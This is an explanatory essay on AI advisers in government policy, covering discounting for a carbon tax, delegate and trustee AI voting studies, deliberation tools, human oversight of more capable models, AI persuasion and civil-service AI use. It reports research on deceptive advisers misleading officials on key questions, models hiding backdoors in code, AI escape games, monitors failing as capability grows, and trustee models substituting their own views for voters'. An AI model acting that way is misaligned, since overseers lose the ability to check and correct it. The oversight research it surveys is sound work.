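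The table assumes 1.5% growth and an η of 1, and changes only δ.

| δ | Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | Weight on welfare in 100 years, compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | $226 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 2% | $138 | 61% |
| 1.5% | 3% | $52 | 23% |
| 3.5% | 5% | $7.60 | 3% |

A minister who would readily approve a 5% discount rate might refuse to sign a statement that people's welfare in 2126 matters 3% as much as her own. She could also defend the 5% rate by predicting much faster growth, which is a factual claim. The adviser should therefore say which reason it relies on.

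The memo could also report the discount rate at which its recommendation changes. Suppose a measure costs $50 now and prevents $1,000 of damage in 100 years. It is worth the money at any rate below about 3%, so an official who favours 1.5% and a colleague who favours 2.5% can both approve it without settling their disagreement. If their rates lead to different recommendations, the memo can give both and leave the choice to someone who is accountable for it.

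### Following people's wishes or their interests

If the ministry asks the adviser to choose anyway, the adviser could use the rate that voters seem to want or the one it thinks would serve them best. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' expressed preferences a delegate, and one who relies on his or her own judgment of voters' interests a trustee. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment for their opinion would be betraying them.

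*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles by having language models vote on American policies. GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary voters. Some policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. Others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and the need to cut carbon emissions.

As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve the voter in each of the next six five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then added up the scores for each vote:

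*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

The trustee chose the vote with the higher total. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and a higher α gives later years more influence. (In a second version, the model gave just one short-term and one long-term score.)

Suppose the policy is a carbon tax. The scores for a poor voter rise from 30 to 80 in steps of ten if it passes, and fall from 60 to 35 in steps of five if it doesn't. With α = 1, yes wins by 330 to 285. With α = 0.5, no wins by about 99 to 77. The vote changes at an α of about 0.84, equivalent to a discount rate of about 3.5% a year. So somebody has to choose a discount rate for the trustee before it can tell the ministry which one to use.

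Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without mentioning a voter. On contested policies, the models voted in line with that opinion more often when they acted as trustees and gave the most weight to the long term. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its opinion 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee, and GPT-4o's matched 63% and 83%. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

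On the topics with expert agreement, trustees generally moved closer to the experts. For example, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all five topics, so a trustee that ignored the voter and voted for what it believed would have produced much the same pattern. The experiment therefore can't distinguish better judgment about people's interests from a tendency to favor the model's own views.

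That pull affected some voters much more than others. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republicans agreed with the model's opinion 19% of the time under the delegate approach and nearly 62% under the trustee approach. For Democrats, agreement fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose by 22 percentage points for voters earning under $50,000 and by five points for those earning over $100,000.

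No real person took part, so Fulay and colleagues couldn't check whether the delegates predicted votes correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. The models are also old. Still, the results suggest that a ministry should be careful when it asks how high the tax should be and who should get the revenue. Those questions are much more like the contested policies than whether emissions should fall, on which experts largely agree. The ministry could ask both how people would vote and what would serve their interests. If poor households would probably vote against a $60 tax that the adviser thinks would benefit them, the memo should say so and give the evidence for overruling them.

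### What people would conclude after reflection

People might accept a trustee more readily if it followed the judgment they would reach themselves with enough time. The philosopher John Rawls described a method for reaching such a judgment, called reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they agree, taking relevant arguments and theories into account.

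For example, an economist might start from the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally, no matter when they live, so δ is zero. This would justify taking a third of everyone's income this year to raise incomes by 1% in each of the next 50 years. If she thinks this asks too much of people who are poor today, she can give up the principle, add an exception for the poor, or decide that her reaction was wrong. Then she tests the resulting view on another case.

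In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for the whole of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as having a superintelligent AI work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had more time to deliberate. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the task as something like "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". HCH, the tree of simulated copies, is more modest because it models only one person's considered judgment.

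All of these ideas work best if reflection leads to a single answer, and it may not. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) accepts that several equilibria may be equally coherent. One economist could settle on a δ of zero and another on 1%, each with principles that fit her judgments perfectly. *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects as unhelpful the idea that all of humanity shares a hidden goal.

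The answer can also depend on when someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports the course of events when she looks back from a chosen time. A household might regret a carbon tax in its second year, when bills have gone up, and approve of it in the fifteenth, after insulating the house. By then, it might approve partly out of habit. An adviser that promises people will come to approve of a policy has to say when, and whether the policy itself will have changed them by then.

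The other objection is that the procedure may determine the result. In HCH, for example, copies who each work for one day may keep a discount rate that a month of reading would change. Someone has to decide how long the copies work and what they read, and that decision needs a justification. Appealing to what people would decide on reflection would require choosing a procedure for that reflection too.

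Reflection can still be a useful guide, but these objections limit what an adviser can claim for it. A ministry could have its economists reflect several times, with different reading lists and different amounts of time, and keep only the conclusions they reach every time. If their discount rates all fall between 1.5% and 2.5%, the $50 measure still passes. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) suggests another way to depend less on extrapolation, which is to hold AI systems to a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, whatever people might want on reflection, and leave room for different values above that. An adviser that met this standard would have to disclose its discount rate, but could still choose from several.

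### Moral judgments that change within days

People also answer the same moral question differently at different times, even without deliberately reflecting on it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this by asking participants which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

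The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. This limits how accurate a delegate can be, because even one that always predicted each person's usual answer would be wrong just as often on these pairs.

People who took longer over a decision gave slightly less consistent answers, perhaps because they found the choices harder. This is only a correlation, and a few extra seconds of thought may not have the same effect as a month of reading, but the result doesn't support the hope that thinking longer makes answers more consistent.

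Some participants relied more and more on the one fact they cared about most. They may have been getting tired or working out what really mattered to them. An adviser should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from reflection, but the choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as record their choices.

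The instability also made people harder to model. One type of model, trained on each person's own choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

These were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few days, so the percentages may not apply to finance officials. But a ministry could easily check its own officials by asking them twice, a month apart, how much weight to give to losses in 2126. If an official changed her answer because of an argument she had read, the adviser has a reason to follow the new answer. If she doesn't remember her first answer and can't explain the second, the adviser should probably show her both.

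### Drafting a statement that a divided group will accept

A carbon tax also has to work for people who disagree with one another. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses language models to look for statements that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. It works as follows:

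1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The group ranks the selected statements and writes criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine drafts revised statements in response, and the group votes again.

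In one experiment, a member of each group received training and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, knowing they would earn a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals.

People agreed more after using the machine. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

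The machine's statements gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%, though the evidence for that shift was marginal, and views on Brexit didn't change.

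The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the drafting. Suppose five people score three statements about a carbon tax out of ten:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Three of the five people prefer A to either alternative, so A wins under the ranking method that the Habermas Machine uses. B has the highest total score, so it wins under a utilitarian rule. C wins under a Rawlsian rule, which considers only the least satisfied person. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier version of the machine used utilitarian and Rawlsian rules. These rules assume that one person's score means the same as another's, and people can gain influence by exaggerating.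 Rankings avoid these problems, but they also discard the fact that Persons 4 and 5 strongly dislike A. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the number of possible statements is practically infinite, so the outcome also depends on which few the machine drafts.

Some critics object to the aim itself. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine gives agreement too much weight, keeps participation private, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. He also points out that participants had no say in the agenda, because a language model generated the questions and the designers removed those likely to cause offence. Tessler and colleagues reply to part of this that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A ministry could use a statement that the country agrees on returning the revenue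 to households but is divided over the rate, as long as the division wasn't understated to win votes.

The machine also doesn't check facts, and the online assembly didn't include the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. A group that wrongly believed a carbon tax would double food prices could agree on a statement that includes this error. People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join deliberation if AI helped to run it. The survey didn't test any AI output.

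Participants still have to read, write and come back for each round, which limits how many will do it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate for them. Each representative would then have to choose between acting as a delegate and acting as a trustee, because when it encounters an argument its owner has never heard, it has to guess whether she would change her mind.

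### A public body to compare models with the public

Governments could also check whether the models they already use reason as the public does. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) propose that the US Congress create a Commission on Public AI Use to measure this. For each field, such as policing or immigration, a committee would write realistic cases and keep them secret until the test so that developers couldn't train models on them. A panel of randomly selected citizens would read the facts and competing arguments, reach a decision and give its reasons. The models would get the same material.

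The commission would score each model on whether it reached a decision similar to the panel's and showed the same concerns and priorities. A model that agreed with the panel for reasons the panel rejected would score lower than one that also shared its reasons. Agencies would give high-scoring models a significant preference when buying AI, but officials could still choose a model that differed from the public if they had a good reason.

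Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that the score would reward similarity rather than quality. If the public is wrong about something, a model that reasons its way to a better answer would lose points, and developers competing for government contracts would have a reason to copy the mistake. On questions that split the public by party, an average would describe a position that almost nobody holds, so Frazier and Reddie would instead test whether a model can present each side fairly.

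A carbon tax would raise both problems, and it is also technical. For technical subjects, Frazier and Reddie propose that the committee establish the facts and the panel make the judgment, as citizens' assemblies have done in Ireland and British Columbia. They admit that in the most specialised fields, a panel may follow whichever expert framing is most persuasive. This could easily happen with the discount rate. If the committee gave the panel damage estimates already discounted at 5%, the citizens would reach a verdict on the tax without deciding how much the next century matters, and the model whose advice matched their verdict would get the highest score.

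## How people weigh advice they cannot check

An official reading an AI adviser's memo sees only the considerations the memo includes, like a citizens' panel given damage estimates with the discount rate already built in. Nearly every arrangement for supervising an adviser ends with a person approving or rejecting something, so it matters how well people do this when they can't check the advice themselves.

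### Whether the person improves on the AI

A ministry could accept whatever its AI adviser recommends. Oversight improves the ministry's decisions only if it leads to better ones than accepting every recommendation would. It isn't enough for an official to do better with the AI than without it, because she may still do worse than the AI alone.

Suppose an adviser answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. An official reviews the answers and overrules 10% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. She turns 90 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, even though she is three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

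If the AI's accuracy is *p*, and the official overrules a share *a* of its right answers and a share *c* of its wrong ones, then:

Joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

This is higher than *p* only if *c*/*a* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. The more accurate the AI is, the better the official must be at telling wrong answers from right ones to avoid making the results worse.

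But this calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad. If rejecting a sound measure costs $1 million in delay and adopting a bad one costs $10 million, the official's 90 mistaken rejections cost $90 million, while catching 30 bad measures saves $300 million. At her error rates, oversight saves money whenever adopting a bad measure costs more than three times as much as rejecting a sound one. She could do better still by reviewing only the decisions where a mistake would be serious.

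Average accuracy is also a poor measure of an adviser that deliberately misleads people. Such a system could answer 990 routine questions correctly and mislead the ministry on the ten that matter most. If the official had an independent 30% chance of catching each misleading answer, she would have a 97% chance of catching at least one, which would give her a reason to re-examine the rest. Her chances would probably be lower in practice, because a deceptive system would choose errors that are hard to spot, and she might mistake a deliberate error for an ordinary one.

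Experiments suggest that people often fail to improve on a good AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The teams usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to improve when creating content. The overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

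### Testing people on questions that only experts can answer

To measure whether people can oversee a model that is more capable than they are, researchers need questions that those people can't answer but someone else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts use the model to do a task as reliably as they can without expert help, and experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors grade the advice only at the end. If a method kept passing such tests, people would have some reason to trust it where no expert can grade the answer.

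Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used questions with known answers instead of expert graders, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words. People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. This was encouraging, but only five people did each task, and the researchers left out the best person in each group because that person had outperformed the model without help.

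Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data and offered a less hopeful explanation. On the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. They averaged 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they would get 82.5% right without the person spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

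This probably explains only part of the result. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, and conversation length made no difference to accuracy on the stories.

A ministry could run its own sandwiching test on household bills, with trainees using the adviser and experienced tax officials grading their work. It couldn't do the same for the tax schedule that jumps in the eighth year, because it has no experts who could grade the work.

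### Research that makes people more confident in wrong answers

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first study, 192 people each discussed four yes-or-no style questions with an OpenAI chatbot that was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before the conversations and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the chatbot's answers. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the chatbot was wrong, which fits the evidence that debate can help human judges.

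The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they first recorded how likely they thought each answer was. Then they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up.

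Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one. An official checking a carbon tax memo could make the same mistake by confirming the fuel prices and household bills but missing that the memo spends the same $1.5 billion twice.

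Some participants received $15 for each right answer, and the bias still appeared. The research helped somewhat, since participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, but they did no better than if they had accepted all of its answers.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time. The group was very small, and individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. But independent research can help a ministry even if it is no more accurate than the AI. If a researcher is right 73% of the time, an AI is right 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on just over 60% of yes-or-no questions and be right on 89% of those. Officials could then concentrate on the questions where the researcher and the AI disagree.

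Agreement would be weaker evidence than this if the researcher and the AI made the same mistakes, especially if the researcher had already seen the AI's answer. The freelancers all recorded a first guess before reading GPT-4's answer, but this evidently didn't prevent the bias. A ministry would do better to have someone finish the research before opening the memo.

### Finding the questions where people can help

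Even without confirmation bias, people can improve on an AI's answers only if they get some questions right that it gets wrong and somebody knows which questions those are. Researchers call it complementarity when people and an AI together produce better answers than either alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining human and AI answers is more accurate than using either alone. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, with questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. On the main set of test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9%. The researchers then tried several rules for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each side was. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, just 0.4 percentage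 points above the model alone.

People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have added about nine points. The actual rules found few of these questions because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

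Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But the help mostly led people to adopt the model's right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly.

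In another test, the model split each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This helped with long documents but not at all with detecting deception. When people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model wrote subquestions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none about the AI's behaviour. A ministry that let its adviser choose which parts of a memo officials should check could run into the same problem.

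People scored slightly higher than the model on one set of deception questions, 83.3% compared with 81.7%. They were good at detecting social manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. An official might similarly help when she has information the adviser lacks, such as what the minister has privately promised the steel industry.

These results don't rule out larger gains. The participants were laypeople, the researchers used only one fairly small model, and the study was far too small to detect a 0.4-point improvement reliably. Economists reviewing advice on taxation might correct more of its mistakes.

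### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

An official who can correct today's adviser may not be able to correct the next one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this by treating oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system that is trying to defeat it. Each has an Elo rating, the kind that chess players use, and the ratings determine the overseer's chance of winning:

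P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400))

*O* is the overseer's rating and *S* is the system's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer who is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one contest, and the model relates that skill to general ability. Below some level of general ability, a player can't play at all. Above a higher level, more ability makes no difference, as when two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between those levels, Engels and colleagues assume that skill rises linearly with general ability, at a rate that can differ between the overseer and the system.

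The estimates of how much extra ability helps each side come from four games that language models played against each other. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't. In another game, one model hid harmful behaviour in a program and a second model inspected it. Extra ability helped the model hiding the behaviour much more than it helped the inspector.

A weak overseer could also work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. More stages make each step easier, but oversight fails if any step fails. Suppose that catching deception is easier than deceiving, so an overseer is rated 400 points above a system of equal general ability. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. If the system is 800 points ahead in general ability, a single overseer is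 rated 400 points below it and wins 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points, each overseer is rated 200 points above the system it checks and wins 76% of the time, so all four win about 33% of the time. Adding a fifth stage lowers this slightly.

The table shows the estimated success rates for overseeing a system 400 points more capable in general, using the best number of stages for each game.

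| Game | What the overseer must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers.

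The percentages aren't reliable forecasts for real oversight, because the games are simple, the researchers instructed the models to deceive, and failures at different stages may be related. But the oversight model helps identify which tasks a ministry can keep supervising. An official doesn't become more capable when a developer releases a better adviser, so she can keep up only on tasks where extra ability soon stops helping the adviser. Checking the arithmetic of a rebate is probably such a task, since even a very capable adviser can't make an incorrect sum correct.

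### When a persuasive adviser wins approval

An official may also accept advice she cannot check because the adviser is persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive leading language models and people are in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

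AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Ordinary people achieved 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed its lead over them to 4.1 points.

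The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote almost 300 words per message and replied nearly instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the checkable claims it made from an average of about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

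Participants were also bad at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

The effect extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by less than 7 pence.

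Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

Officials might be harder to persuade than paid survey participants, and the researchers had instructed these models to persuade. But training an adviser on officials' approval would also reward persuasiveness. If officials respond as the participants did, the adviser will learn to add more claims, and false claims will persuade officials about as well as true ones.

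An official's approval is a poor measure of fidelity. If she approves a $60 carbon tax after reading a long memo, the adviser may have helped her reach the view she would hold on reflection, or it may have overwhelmed her with information. A ministry could test this by giving half its officials a memo recommending $60 and the other half an equally long memo recommending $40. If most officials in each group approve the rate their memo recommended, their approval depends more on the memo than on the tax.

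Asking officials again several months later, without the memo, would also help. An opinion that lasts is better evidence of what someone would endorse on reflection than one recorded minutes after reading. But officials can forget a good argument, so a change of mind wouldn't prove the advice was bad.

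## AI advice in government: uses, rules and tests

Officials mostly use AI for work they could do themselves with enough time, such as sorting letters and summarising reports. This largely avoids the problem of judging advice that nobody can check, although a few uses come close to raising it.

### Sorting what the public thinks

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team. The Incubator built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult suggests themes for each question, the policy team edits and approves the list, and a language model then records which themes each response mentions. A ministry consulting on a carbon tax might learn that 40% of responses mention household bills and 15% mention factory jobs.

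The AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* claims that the tool is at least as accurate as people. Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* gives a fairer figure, reporting that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

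Even that probably overstates Consult's performance, because reviewers who see its answer first may tend to accept it. The same problem affects a larger evaluation, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses on reforming disability benefits. Single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, while pairs of reviewers gave identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

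The design makes this result likely even if Consult is inaccurate. Suppose Consult gets 40 of 100 responses wrong. Two reviewers start from its answers, and each corrects a different 20 of the errors. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on 80 responses, but they agree with each other on only 60. Consult then looks more reliable than the reviewers, even though every change they made was right.

In an earlier and much smaller test, people labelled the responses themselves, and a senior policy adviser decided which themes were correct. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT: Consult* (2025) reports that two other advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70% to 73% of the time, while Consult matched them 62% of the time. Consult was over 120 times faster than the people, who sometimes skipped responses or put labels in the wrong place.

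A few misfiled responses may not matter if officials mainly want to know which concerns are most common. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers' corrections moved themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places. Errors matter more when they mainly affect one group. The Incubator found no difference by disability, but Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a similar tool that was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. Officials review that tool's list of themes, but this doesn't correct responses filed under the wrong theme. The Department for Transport compared the tool's analysis with people's in a blind test, which avoids the flaw in the Consult evaluations.

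Consult's added capability is mostly speed. It keeps some fidelity because officials approve the themes and can read any response behind a count. But it can't check whether people are right about their bills, and a count gives a form letter as much weight as a fuel company's explanation of why the tax would be hard to collect. The water review team therefore also read responses from interested organisations in full. Counts may also become less informative, since AI makes it easy for campaigners to produce thousands of responses.

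### Drafting documents and saving time

Another British tool, Redbox, helped officials summarise documents and draft briefing notes, and had 5,330 users at its peak. The government stopped developing it after technology companies began offering similar tools within software that departments already used. The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version for sensitive material and now calls it DBT Assist (Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to Assist*).

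That department planned to evaluate Redbox and Microsoft's Copilot. In *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025) describe asking staff to keep diaries for a week. For Copilot, they also describe watching people do the same task with and without it.

Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that people who used Copilot to analyse data in Excel took longer and were less accurate, although the diaries had suggested it might save time on data analysis. Copilot users made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. The diary study had a response rate of only 32%, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation*. The trial ran in late 2024, so today's tools may do better,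 but it shows that people can misjudge how much an AI helps them.

Some larger surveys rely on people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. In the UK government's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), 27% of staff in the median organisation thought AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 76% expected it to change their job within five years. The share reporting that saving was 57% in the technology department and 22% in the tax office. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that it was at least half at the Treasury, which would probably handle a carbon tax.

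Other figures are similar. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that staff in a trial at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day. In Japan, officials using the government's Gennai platform reported saving 110 minutes a week (UA.News, *AI saved Japanese civil servants 110 minutes weekly*).

Time saved is a poor measure of the quality of advice, and most of this work isn't advice. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, Bowie (2026) reports on a survey by the FDA, a union for senior civil servants. It found that nearly two in three managers had used AI, and nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administration. When AI drafts a note and an official supplies the argument, the advice still depends on the official's reasoning and the gain in capability is small. This changes if AI also supplies the argument and the official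 only edits the wording.

### Who may write an official document

Several Irish departments try to prevent this by restricting what AI can write. The Irish Times reported their rules, based on ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. The finance department's interim strategy says staff should not use AI to generate memos for the government, ministerial speeches or answers to parliamentary questions, though they can use it as an aid. The agriculture department doesn't permit AI for policy documents. The transport department allows AI to write first drafts of some official documents, but not answers to parliamentary questions. The enterprise department lets staff use AI to write first drafts and support decisions, and holds them fully responsible for the result.

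These rules give up some speed to keep officials responsible for what the government says. But most of them control the writing more than the reasoning. An official could ask a model what carbon tax to recommend and what the three best arguments for it are, then write the memo herself. The recommendation would still be the model's. Another official might work out the rate herself and have a model tidy her paragraphs, which a ban on AI-written text could forbid even though the reasoning is all hers.

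Disclosure rules could deal with this better. Ireland's children's department requires staff to say when AI has generated content, and its enterprise department tells staff to be transparent about any significant use of AI. A ministry could also require officials to disclose when a recommendation or an important argument came from a model, even if they wrote the final text themselves. This would be hard to enforce, but a minister would know which parts of the memo to question.

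Britain's technology secretary and AI minister don't use chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu, and a government spokesperson said that ministers make the final decisions. That matters less if AI has already shaped the options they choose from. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that officials used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for housing, schools and hospitals, and that an act of parliament contains text written by a language model. Most of the people Dunn interviewed asked not to be named, so outsiders can't easily check how much the AI analysis affected the budgets.

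### Four ways to read the same documents

Even when AI only summarises evidence, the way officials set it up can change what a minister sees. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a Cambridge study in which Diane Coyle and Aleksei Turobov used four methods to find the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. Most of the methods began by giving passages short labels called codes.

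| Method | What it produced | Quotations to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The standard of depth for the other methods | Yes, from their own reading |
| A statistical model looked for words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No |
| Researchers worked with a custom version of GPT-4 | 713 codes, which the researchers built into 12 themes | Yes, for every code |
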